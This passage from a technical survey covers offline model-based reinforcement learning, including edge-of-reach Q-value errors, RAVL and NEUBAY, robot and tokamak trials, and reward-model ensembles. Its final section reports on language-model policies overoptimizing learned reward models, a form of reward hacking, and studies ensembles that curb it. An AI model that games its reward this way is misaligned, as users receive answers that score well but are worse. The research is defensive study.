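| Medium-expert | 108.2 → 84.9 | 112.6 → 6.1 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

The average over the nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure on most environments, which fits Walker2d and two of the three Hopper datasets. HalfCheetah lost little except on medium-expert data. (The two scores of 72.2 have the same standard deviation as well, so one of them may be a copying slip.)

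They also blended the learned model's predictions with the simulator's in different proportions on walker2d-medium-expert. MOPO's score collapsed as the blend approached the simulator, although they tried values of λ from 1 to 200. Improving only the dynamics model could therefore make the policy worse.

Online reinforcement learning in a perfect simulator runs full episodes, and it works. The failing procedure uses the same simulator and differs only in that its episodes start in recorded states and stop after a few steps, so the experiment isolates the effect of this difference, even if nobody with a perfect simulator would otherwise use such short rollouts.

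The result does not apply equally well to every method. Sims and colleagues include MOReL among the methods that would fail, because its measure of disagreement would also be zero. However, Ni and colleagues point out that MOReL can simulate up to 500 steps, so without its penalty it would still differ from MOPO in rollout length, the feature at issue.

### States that only the last step reaches

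The failure comes from how a Q-function learns. Suppose a robot moves along a line, at most one position per step. The dataset covers positions 0, 1 and 2, and each simulated rollout starts at one of these and lasts two steps.

| Position | When a rollout can reach it | Does any simulated step start there? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | At the start | Yes |
| 3 | After the first step, from position 2 | Yes, the rollout's second step |
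| 4 | Only after the second step | No, the rollout has ended |

Training corrects Q(s, a) only for states in which some step starts, so nothing ever corrects the Q-values at position 4. Training still uses them, because the target for stepping from 3 to 4 is

r + γ · Q(4, a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would choose at position 4. If the network happens to value position 4 at 500 when it is worth 50, training will teach it that position 3 is worth nearly 500 too, and the error then moves on to position 2. Sims and colleagues call position 4 an *edge-of-reach* state. Some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it earlier. They prove that an error of ε there adds γ^j · ε to the estimate j steps earlier. At γ = 0.99, an error five steps away still arrives at 95% of its size.

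The error can also compound, because the same network estimates the value of every position. Suppose it extrapolates a rising trend, so that its value for position 4 is always 5% above its value for position 3. Each round of training then multiplies the value at position 3 by 0.99 · 1.05, or about 1.04, before adding the reward. After 100 rounds the value has grown about 48-fold, and after 500 rounds about 260 million-fold. If the network extrapolated a flat line instead, the factor would be 0.99 and the value would settle. The policy worsens the error because it is trained to maximize value, so it starts to steer its rollouts towards the edge.

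This argument holds even if the model predicts every next state correctly. Offline methods without a dynamics model have a similar problem with actions, because their targets use the values of actions that the dataset doesn't contain. Simulated steps solve this by letting the policy try its own actions, but cutting the rollouts short creates the same problem for states.

Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a small environment where the state is a point on a plane and each action moves it. Rollouts started in a square around the origin and lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The policy improved for the first 25 rounds of training. Its Q-values then drifted upwards, and after about 160 rounds the policy was reaching edge-of-reach states, where no experience could correct it. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of the reward.

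They then replaced only the Q-values at edge-of-reach states with the correct ones. This affected only 0.4% of the states in training, yet it removed the problem entirely. This is strong evidence about the cause because nothing else changed, but the experiment used an environment with two coordinates and no model errors.

### Ruling out exploited rewards

On D4RL, the evidence is less direct. With a learned model and no penalty, the Q-values on walker2d-medium-expert rose beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward r adds up to 100r, so the policy would have needed rewards of about 10⁸ per step to justify such values. Sims and colleagues recorded the rewards that the policy actually collected in the model:

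| Dataset | Average reward per step in the model | Average reward per step with the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Inflated rewards cannot have caused the explosion, because the policy was not collecting them. Even a reward of 10 at every step would add up to only 1,000.

These averages can't rule out smaller effects. A model that wrongly keeps the robot upright could give ordinary rewards for steps when the real robot would be lying on the floor, which could easily ruin a policy without producing enormous Q-values. The measurements therefore explain why training without a penalty diverged on these datasets, but model errors may still matter once something else has stopped the divergence.

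### RAVL: pessimism about values instead of dynamics

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, drops the penalty on the dynamics model and trains N Q-functions towards the target

r + γ · lowest Qᵢ(s′, a′).

RAVL takes the minimum over an ensemble of Q-functions, as SAC-N does, and also uses the EDAC term that pushes the members' gradients apart. No simulated step trains the Q-functions at edge-of-reach states, so they should disagree there and their minimum should be low. In the small environment on a plane, their spread was much higher at those states. Ten Q-functions were enough for every D4RL dataset except hopper-medium-expert, which needed 30.

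Taking the minimum over the Q-functions restricts the policy less in RAVL than in SAC-N or EDAC. SAC-N and EDAC train only on recorded steps, so their Q-functions disagree about any action that differs from the recorded ones, and the minimum keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. RAVL trains mostly on rollouts of the current policy, so its Q-functions are trained on the policy's own actions, and only unfamiliar states incur a large penalty. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, EDAC scored 61.3 and RAVL 74.9.

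With perfect dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 over nine datasets and MOBILE averaged 38.5. With learned dynamics, RAVL averaged 93.8 and MOBILE 96.7. RAVL, which ignores the dynamics model's uncertainty, came within three points of MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes it.

RAVL still depends on an ensemble, and its Q-functions could all overestimate the value of the same edge-of-reach state. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that shared targets can turn a penalty into a bonus, and in principle this applies to RAVL, whose Q-functions share one target. The weight of the diversity term also needed tuning. Sims and colleagues call RAVL stable across settings, but its score on halfcheetah-medium-replay ranged from 61.7 to 74.9 as that weight varied.

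The RAVL paper also offers an explanation of why dynamics penalties work. Edge-of-reach states and steps with high model uncertainty both tend to lie far from the data, so a penalty on uncertain steps also discourages the policy from approaching the edge. MOPO's penalty did correlate with the spread of RAVL's Q-functions, but only at 0.49 on hopper-medium-replay, 0.43 on walker2d-medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah-medium. These correlations suggest that the two guards overlap only partly.

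Sims and colleagues found that RAVL worked better with the dynamics penalty (λ = 10) than without it on tasks where the agent learns from camera images. Images are much harder to model than joint angles, so errors in the dynamics probably matter more on these tasks. Their conclusion about D4RL depends on its dynamics models being very accurate over short rollouts, and they present edge-of-reach states and model errors as separate problems that can occur together.

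### NEUBAY: long rollouts and no penalty

If short rollouts cause the trouble, another remedy is to lengthen them. Ni and colleagues do this in NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), which treats the ensemble as a sample of the environments that the real one might be. The policy maximizes its average return over these environments, without extra weight on the bad ones. A simulated rollout works as follows:

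1. Pick a random point in a recorded episode and one of 100 dynamics models, and keep that model for the whole rollout.
2. Let the policy choose an action. The policy has a memory, so its choice can depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far.
3. Let the chosen model predict the next state and reward, without a penalty.
4. Stop if the 100 members disagree about this step more than they do about any recorded step. Otherwise continue, at most to the end of the episode.

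Because the policy isn't told which of the 100 models it is in, it can learn to try something, observe the result and adjust. This is how the unpenalized agent in the slot machine example found the better machine. NEUBAY doesn't penalize the policy when disagreement ends a rollout. Its Q-function estimates what would have followed, whereas MOReL would send the policy to the HALT state, where it would lose reward forever.

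The argument for long rollouts is that they give the Q-function's estimate less weight. The target for the first action is the sum of H predicted rewards and a final estimate with weight γ^H, as in the score that TD-MPC planners use. At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 for five steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512, so an overrated final state hardly affects the start of a long rollout. It affects the steps just before the end as much as in a short rollout. Cutting rollouts off at high disagreement also produces final states that resemble edge-of-reach states, because few or no simulated steps start from them. Long rollouts still help because most steps in a 500-step rollout are far from the end.

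Long rollouts need a model whose predictions don't diverge. Ni and colleagues normalize the activations inside each model, which fixes their norm at √n for a layer of n units. With an output layer W, the predicted state can then change by at most √n · ‖W‖ per step, so it can grow no faster than linearly with rollout length. Without the normalization, predicted states in a HalfCheetah test diverged after about ten steps. The limit keeps predictions within a plausible range but does not make them correct.

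On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps, and the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. MOPO's rollouts lasted only a few steps.

### What happened when NEUBAY lost a part

The next table shows average scores after a single change to NEUBAY. The columns cover the D4RL walkers, the walkers of the NeoRL benchmark, Adroit tasks with a robot hand, and antmaze. The NeoRL data covers a narrower range of behaviour than the D4RL data. For Adroit and antmaze, Ni and colleagues averaged only over tasks with non-zero scores.

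| Change | D4RL walkers | NeoRL walkers | Adroit | Antmaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Stop at the 99.9th percentile of recorded disagreement | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| Stop at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Stop at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Add a disagreement penalty, λ = 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Add a disagreement penalty, λ = 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
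| Use 5 members instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Remove the memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Lowering NEUBAY's threshold did the most damage on the walkers, and with the 90th percentile the score was close to zero on 16 datasets. A lower threshold ends a rollout at milder disagreement, so it should have helped if model errors were the main danger. The Q-values in these failed runs were far higher than the policies' real performance warranted, as Sims and colleagues also saw. A lower threshold also makes rollouts far shorter. If each simulated step were as uncertain as a random recorded step, a threshold at the 90th percentile would end a rollout after about ten steps on average.

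Removing the memory lowered the score by 4.3 points on the D4RL walkers and raised it by 2.1 on NeoRL. So on walking robots, long rollouts seem to matter more than the ability to adapt during an episode, though the memory was essential on antmaze. Reducing the ensemble from 100 members to five lowered scores on all four benchmarks, possibly because a larger ensemble gives better cut-offs, more varied training environments, or both.

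The small penalty left the average on the D4RL walkers unchanged because gains and losses on individual datasets cancelled out. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper-medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper-random. Each dataset needed a different λ, and Ni and colleagues found the right value for each by testing policies in the simulator.

### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

NEUBAY had the best average score so far on seven of 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Its average on each benchmark was below the best competitor's: 80.1 against 83.6 on the D4RL walkers, 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, 21.1 against 28.1 on Adroit, and 28.8 against 64.9 on antmaze. The Adroit and antmaze averages include the tasks with zero scores, and the competitor on both is the best method that also uses a dynamics model.

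| Kind of dataset | Number | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality behaviour | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow variety | 15 | 3 |

The weak results on narrow data are consistent with an agent that lacks pessimism. Such data contains little information about what happens after a mistake, and a neutral agent doesn't avoid uncertain actions. On low-quality data there is more to gain from trying something new. But the slot machine argument doesn't explain everything, because NEUBAY also beat the previous best on walker2d-medium, a narrow dataset, by 106.4 to 95.5.

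Ni and colleagues used the simulator to tune NEUBAY, as was done for most of its competitors. For each dataset, they chose the memory's learning rate and the share of recorded steps in the training data according to the policy's real score. They suggest choosing settings by the policy's score in the ensemble instead, but this would miss an error shared by all members, since they would all give the same bad policy a high score.

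### Bayesian methods that stay pessimistic

Ni and colleagues are unusual in dropping the penalty. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the ensemble as a set of possible environments, but they keep a penalty on disagreement. Their method tracks a belief, one probability per member, and updates it after each step:

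new belief in member i ∝ old belief in member i × probability that member i gave to what happened.

If two members start at 50% each and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the observed step, the belief becomes 80% and 20%. A tree search then explores possible actions under the current belief, and the policy learns from the results.

Chen and colleagues keep the penalty because all the members learned from the same fixed dataset, so there may be regions where none of them predicts well. A belief over the members cannot handle this case. If every member predicts that a lunge ends upright and the robot falls, they all gave the fall a tiny probability, but the new beliefs must still add up to one, so the update only shifts belief towards whichever member was least wrong. The penalty, which is MOBILE's, would not help either if the members agreed on the lunge. Chen and colleagues rely on them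 disagreeing in such regions.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, replace the explicit penalty with aversion to risk. Their method, 1R2R, draws many possible next states from the ensemble and trains the policy on the worse ones. One version uses the average value of the worst 10%. If the values of the next states are normally distributed, that average lies 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule amounts to a penalty with λ ≈ 1.75. The standard deviation includes both ensemble disagreement and predicted noise, so the policy also avoids actions that are risky because the environment is random. This can help in a hospital but can be a drawback for a robot that should maximize its average speed.

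### Pessimism without uncertainty estimates

Two methods are pessimistic without measuring uncertainty, so their pessimism doesn't depend on disagreement between networks. COMBO (2021) trains its Q-function on recorded and simulated steps and adds the term from CQL that pushes down the values of actions outside the data. RAMBO (2022) keeps training the dynamics model against the policy, so that the model predicts next states that are bad for the policy while still fitting the recorded steps.

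Ni and colleagues list average scores on the 12 D4RL walker datasets of 66.8 for COMBO, 68.9 for RAMBO, 70.3 for MOPO and 80.0 for MOBILE. COMBO and RAMBO, which don't estimate uncertainty, therefore did about as well as MOPO but clearly worse than MOBILE, which measures disagreement about value. COMBO and RAMBO differed much more on some datasets than on average. RAMBO scored 86.9 and COMBO 56.0 on walker2d-medium-replay, while COMBO scored 103.3 and RAMBO 68.3 on walker2d-medium-expert.

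Sims and colleagues say that COMBO and RAMBO also fail to address edge-of-reach states and so break down as models improve. Their experiment doesn't establish this for COMBO, because they tested only penalties that disappear with a perfect model. COMBO's CQL term acts on the Q-function and would remain.

Work from 2026 has mostly kept uncertainty estimates but changed what they measure. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses an energy score to end unreliable rollouts and an ensemble to set the penalty. Each ensemble member generates several next states and averages their Q-values, and the penalty is the standard deviation of these averages across members. States beyond the energy threshold are given a value of zero, so the Q-function does not rely on an untrained estimate where a rollout ends. PhyB, a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues,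 also applies its pessimism in the Q-function's target.

### How to read a D4RL score

If a new disagreement penalty raises a method's D4RL average by ten points, the gain could have several causes. The most obvious is that the ensemble detected errors in the dynamics model and the policy learned to avoid them. But the penalty may only have kept rollouts near the data, where the Q-function has trained on most states. Or it may have lowered the Q-values enough to stop them from exploding, regardless of where the model was wrong.

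MOPO's ablation cannot separate these explanations, because Yu and colleagues compared returns rather than Q-values. The perfect-model experiment shows that the failure can occur without model errors, but it removed the errors and the penalty together. A more decisive test would take the next states from the simulator and still subtract the penalty computed by the learned ensemble. If the policy then scored as well as it does with the learned model, the penalty's benefit on that dataset would have little to do with detecting model errors.

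Some results do suggest that the penalty helps by detecting model errors. NEUBAY's long rollouts should leave few edge-of-reach states, yet a disagreement penalty nearly doubled its score on hopper-medium. With few such states to cause errors in the Q-function, the penalty was most likely guarding against errors in the dynamics model. Similarly, RAVL still benefited from a dynamics penalty on the camera tasks. Both results come from settings where the data is narrow or the model is hard to learn, and the D4RL average gives such settings little weight.

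Scores also change for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. MOPO averaged 36.7 on the 12 walker datasets in the original experiments and 70.3 in the list that Ni and colleagues compiled six years later for a later version of the datasets. The penalty is nominally the same in both. This 34-point difference is larger than most of the gains that researchers have attributed to better uncertainty estimates.

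## Trials on robots and fusion devices

In a simulator, researchers can look up the true next state and test hundreds of policies to choose λ, but on a physical machine they can't observe the result of a step the machine never took, and every test takes time or risks damage. A few groups have run ensemble-based policies and planners on a robot hand, legged robots and a fusion device. The results are encouraging, but few of the trials isolate the ensemble's contribution.

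### A robot hand and robot arms

Nagabandi and colleagues, in *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), planned with an ensemble of dynamics models to make a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom roll two Baoding balls around each other in its palm. The hand learned only from real attempts. A camera tracked the balls, and when the hand dropped them, a ramp funnelled them to a second robot, which put them back. After less than two hours of training, the hand turned the balls by 90 degrees without a drop about 100% of the time, and by 180 degrees about 54% of the time.

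This is the easy setting for an ensemble, because every plan that exploited the model's errors ended in a real drop and became training data. The success rates do not measure how far the planner's predictions were off. The hardware has delays, so a late command could cause a drop as easily as an overrated plan could.

*Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) trains a model on data already recorded on a real robot, then continues training on newly collected data. A guard against model errors therefore has to work only until the new data arrives.

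*RB2* (2022), a benchmark for robot manipulation, applies MOReL to a fixed dataset of good demonstrations, noisy copies of them and random movements. A person marks when each demonstration succeeds, and the reward is 0 before that moment and 1 from then on. *RB2* keeps MOReL's penalty on unknown regions but uses a planner that starts from a policy trained to imitate the recorded actions. If the arm succeeds, much of that success may come from the imitation policy. Checking this would require running the imitation policy alone, and then the planner without the penalty.

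### Legged robots at three strengths of penalty

The best hardware evidence for an ensemble penalty comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. Chenhao Li, Andreas Krause and Marco Hutter trained walking policies entirely from fixed datasets and ran them on the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. To their knowledge, nobody had previously run an offline method with an uncertainty penalty on full-scale tasks on a physical robot.

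Their dynamics model takes the last 32 states and actions as input, and its five output networks each predict the next state. At each simulated step, the method subtracts λ times the spread of the five mean predictions from the reward. The paper defines the spread as a variance, but the released code computes a standard deviation, and *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports that the first author confirmed the code as the intended version. At λ = 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.1 per step, while the corresponding variance would lower it by 0.01.

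The policy had many chances to find errors. Each of the 2,500 training updates simulated 4,096 robots for 100 time steps, or two seconds of walking, for a total of about a billion simulated steps from 6 million recorded ones. MOPO, which supplied the idea of the penalty, simulates only a few steps at a time.

According to ETH Zurich's project page, the robots walked unsteadily, collided or could not walk at all when the penalty was too weak, although the model had predicted high returns. When it was too strong, they stood still or made small, useless movements. At λ = 1 they walked stably. Hardware trials rarely include a control without the guard, but the policies trained with a weak penalty come close to one, and their failures make it likely that the penalty was necessary.

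Li and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty weight λ needs careful tuning and may have to change from task to task, and users would have to do that tuning on a real robot. Setting λ too high is at least the safer mistake, since a robot that stands still does no damage. Users could therefore start with a large λ and lower it until the robot moves, though this still takes several trials.

Li and colleagues compared their offline policies with policies trained in a physics simulator without a learned model. According to the project page, the offline policies performed about as well, and better once the dataset included a modest amount of real robot data. That advantage is weak evidence that the ensemble helped, because the simulator-trained policies had no real data to learn from.

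The real data came from about an hour of walking, or 200,000 steps. An expert policy controlled the robot, which never fell or collided. It followed random velocity commands, excluding any that would have taken it outside a rectangular boundary. Li and colleagues found that this data alone was not enough for fully stable training, partly because it lacks labels for ground contact, which the reward depends on. They therefore added data with those labels from a physics simulator.

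The paper does not give the number of hardware trials. It does plot, for different values of λ, the return in the model beside the return in what it calls the real dynamics, and the two diverge when the penalty is weak.

The penalty worked even though it seems to have been well below the model's error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found that in the released model, whose ensemble members share about 89% of their parameters, the spread was 8.3 times smaller than the prediction error at the first step, before any error could accumulate. The released model may not be the one used in the hardware runs, but if the two are similar, a penalty can be sufficient in practice even if it isn't the upper bound on error that MOPO's proof requires.

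### Rebuilding the walking model

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) followed up *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* by training policies in many versions of this dynamics model. The tests ran in a hand-built physics simulation of ANYmal D, not on a real robot. The policy that Li and colleagues released walks well there, falling in one of 80 episodes.

In a pilot, Singh compared the released model with three rebuilt ones. The policy from the released model fell in one episode out of ten. The policies from the rebuilt models fell every time, although those models predicted higher returns (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07), as one would expect if the policies were exploiting model errors. The rebuilt models were single networks, so there was no disagreement to penalize, but they had also learned from a recording of only 10,000 steps, in which the robot never fell.

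The second difference seems to matter more. Inside the rebuilt models, at most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 physics episodes. Singh then rebuilt the model with five output networks and trained it on the same recording. One policy stood still and another fell every time. The five networks predict the next state, while a separate network predicts when an episode ends, so disagreement among the five does not directly indicate a fall that the separate network fails to predict.

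More data did not prevent failure. Singh generated 6 million steps of varied behaviour in the physics simulation and trained five-member models on them. In one of these, the policy learned to end each simulated episode immediately, and over 2,000 updates the episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. The penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so every further step had a negative reward, while ending the episode counted as zero. Singh attributes part of the failure to mistakes in training the models, which weighted the parts of the state badly and were trained on only about a tenth of the data.

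Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to which models would produce walking policies. Singh fine-tuned the released model on data from the physics simulation and tested 18 of the resulting models. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Running the released walking policy inside each model ranked the models well, but this was a secondary test, and it requires a policy that already walks.

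Singh's audit does not overturn the hardware result. Singh worked on a 2017 laptop, used 500 policy updates instead of 2,500, and tested one gait on flat ground. Even policies trained in the released model scored only about 0.6 on a walking scale, compared with 0.94 for the released policy. But the audit shows that the robots' walking depended on much besides the penalty.

### Plasma control on the DIII-D tokamak

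A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a hot plasma for fusion. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, using only records of past experiments. In 2023, co-author Ian Char and others had used learned models of DIII-D to train controllers for plasma pressure and differential rotation. The new task was to control the plasma's rotation speed at every point from core to edge by adjusting particle beams, microwave heating and gas.

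The records cover about 18,000 experiments, called shots, each lasting about four seconds. Sonker and colleagues trained 25 dynamics models on them and drew one at random for each simulated shot. They deliberately left out an uncertainty penalty. They argue that where the models disagree, the simulated next states are more spread out, so the policy gets fewer simulated steps in uncertain regions.

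A simpler reason this could work is that the reward already penalizes disagreement. It is the negative squared distance between the real and the target rotation, so its average over the ensemble falls as the predictions spread out. If the target is 10 and three members predict 8, 10 and 12, the average reward is −2.67, compared with 0 if all three predict 10. The difference equals the variance of the predictions, so an explicit penalty counts the same disagreement twice. The reward also can't exceed zero, which leaves less to exploit than a reward for speed does.

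Before using the tokamak, Sonker and colleagues compared algorithms in the learned model using the reference shot for the planned experiment and two others from the same session.

| Method | Pessimism | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| PPO in the 25 models | No explicit penalty | 29.5 |
| EDAC | Lowest of several Q-functions | 32.1 |
| MOBILE | Disagreement about value | 33.0 |
| Imitation of recorded actions | None | 36.5 |
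| RAMBO | Model trained against the policy | 40.1 |
| CQL | Lower values for unrecorded actions | 80.8 |
| MOPO | Predicted variance | 84.6 |

They concluded that conservative penalties made the policies too cautious in this task, and chose PPO for the tokamak. But the comparison is biased in PPO's favour, because the test environment was the average prediction of the same ensemble in which PPO had trained. If all 25 models share an error, a policy that exploits it scores well in both training and testing, and a penalty that discourages this can only lower the score. MOPO may have done poorly for other reasons too, but this comparison could not have shown a benefit from guarding against shared errors.

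Sonker and colleagues then ran the PPO policy on DIII-D and call the results promising. The run tested their stated assumption that the true plasma lies within the range spanned by their 25 models. It also exposed the policy to an error that disagreement among those models could not reveal, because all of them learned from careful reconstructions of the plasma that are not available in real time. During a shot, the policy receives faster, noisier estimates from another neural network. Sonker and colleagues prepared for this by adding random noise to the policy's inputs during training.

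The ensemble is not used during the shot itself. The policy has to act every 20 milliseconds, and a planner was judged to need too many rollouts for each decision. On the robot hand, the dynamics models are still used while the hand moves.

Other work with DIII-D data takes place entirely in learned models. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats an ensemble that Char and colleagues trained on the machine's records as the real plasma, and generates a dataset of 111,305 steps by replaying recorded control signals through it. The benchmark *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) also uses one learned model both to generate the training data and to test the finished policies.

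These experiments test penalties more fairly than those in the table above, because the algorithms learn from the generated data and do not train in the model that tests them. Their errors lower their scores, as in D4RL. But the "plasma" is a neural network, which may be easier for another network to imitate than a real plasma, so a good score is still a simulation result.

### The weight of a successful trial

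A physical trial includes the effects of every error that matters, even those the ensemble members share. If ANYmal D walks, no shared error on the path it took was bad enough to make it fall. The policy's expected return may still be too high for a manoeuvre the trial didn't require, such as recovering from a push.

The small number of trials also limits the conclusion. If a robot completes ten runs without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and after 30 such runs it could be nearly 10%. Repeated runs of one policy don't measure how often the training method produces a good one. In four of the 18 cases in Singh's tests of the fine-tuned models, only one of the first two policies trained in the same model could make the robot walk.

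To run a control without the ensemble, researchers would have to test a policy they expect to fail on a machine they would then have to repair, so they seldom do it, and the weak-penalty runs of Li and colleagues are valuable for this reason. Researchers can also easily leave failures out of a publication. If a training method yields a working policy one time in three, a group that trains five policies has an 87% chance of getting at least one that works. A video of that policy looks the same as a video from a group whose first attempt succeeded.

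The replay test loads a policy's simulated states into the true simulator. It has no equivalent on hardware, because researchers cannot put a real robot into every posture that a model predicts. They could still record the ensemble's disagreement at each step of a real run and compare it with the model's error in predicting the next state. This would need no extra trials, but it would cover only the states that the robot reached, including the last ones before a fall.

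## Reward-model ensembles under language-model training

An optimizer's choices are easier to check in language models than on physical robots. Developers often train a language model to write answers that a learned reward model scores highly, and this training tends to find answers whose scores are too high, just as a planner finds the errors in a dynamics model. Researchers can check these answers with a stronger evaluator or, in mathematics, against a known solution. Here the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, the language model is the policy, and the ensemble is a set of reward models that score the answer.

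### Scores learned from comparisons

A *reward model* is a network that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers to give any answer a single score. If it scores answers A and B at r_A and r_B, the usual training assumes that people prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

so a lead of one point means that they prefer A 73% of the time. Only differences matter, which creates a problem for ensembles. One member can score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do and still fit the comparisons equally well. The lowest score would then always come from that member, and the others would have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

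*Best-of-n selection* draws n answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. *Overoptimization* occurs when further optimization raises the learned score but lowers the true quality of the answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the optimized policy. They measured optimization by the *KL divergence* between the optimized policy and the original one, which is 0 if the two answer alike and grows as their answers diverge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates their empirical law that the gold score at first rises like the square root of the KL divergence, then falls beyond some point.

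For best-of-n, the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 for n = 64 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. Reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, can produce a much larger divergence. It normally includes a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward in proportion to the divergence. The penalty restrains the policy without measuring uncertainty, much like the terms that keep an offline robot policy near the recorded actions.

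### Five reward models built on one network

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added an ensemble to this setup. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. A language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. In some experiments they reversed 25% of these labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, differing only in the random seed of the final training.

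They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. For scores of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 0.5, the results are 2, 1 and 1.67.

With the 44-million-parameter reward models, best-of-n selection did not overoptimize under the lowest score or the variance penalty, even at n = 12,500. It did overoptimize under the plain average when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. Win rates are easier to interpret. They give the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than the single model's, so 50% means no gain. The table shows the results with noisy labels.

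| Size of reward models | Best-of-n, average | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, average | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n selection, most of the gain came from averaging, and the penalty added one to four points. Under PPO, the penalty added seven or eight points. The PPO figures varied by three to four points depending on which single model was used for comparison, so the difference between the two settings is imprecise. Still, it makes sense that a penalty should matter more when the optimizer can move further from the original answers.

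In Coste and colleagues' experiments, PPO without a KL penalty still overoptimized under every ensemble rule, though less under the two pessimistic ones. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to either pessimistic rule stopped the overoptimization with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up clearly worse. An extended run of 10,000 PPO steps, with noisy labels and the small KL penalty, also stayed stable. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty alone did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so the ensemble seems to have been necessary here.

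Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their average, but only by about 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1. Penalized training favours agreement whether or not the members are right, so the gold score is better evidence. It was also measured on a penalized policy, which the replay test of Lu and colleagues did not include.

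A policy can do well on the gold score and still get its facts wrong. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on the lowest score and the one trained with the variance penalty both chose Seattle-Tacoma, but one put it 43 miles away and the other 70.

Ensemble members can share more than they did in these experiments. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, 2024) put three scoring layers on top of one network and found that this also reduced overoptimization under PPO. The design takes little extra compute, but any error in the shared network affects all three scores.

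### Errors inherited from pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much a shared starting network matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, or 25 per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that do not contradict their source. The training data for the first two were human preferences.

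The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, accuracy on the Reddit task was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models agreed much less about the answers that best-of-n selected. The next table shows how they scored the best of 64 summaries.

| Size of reward model | Score from the model that selected | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other runs |
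|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

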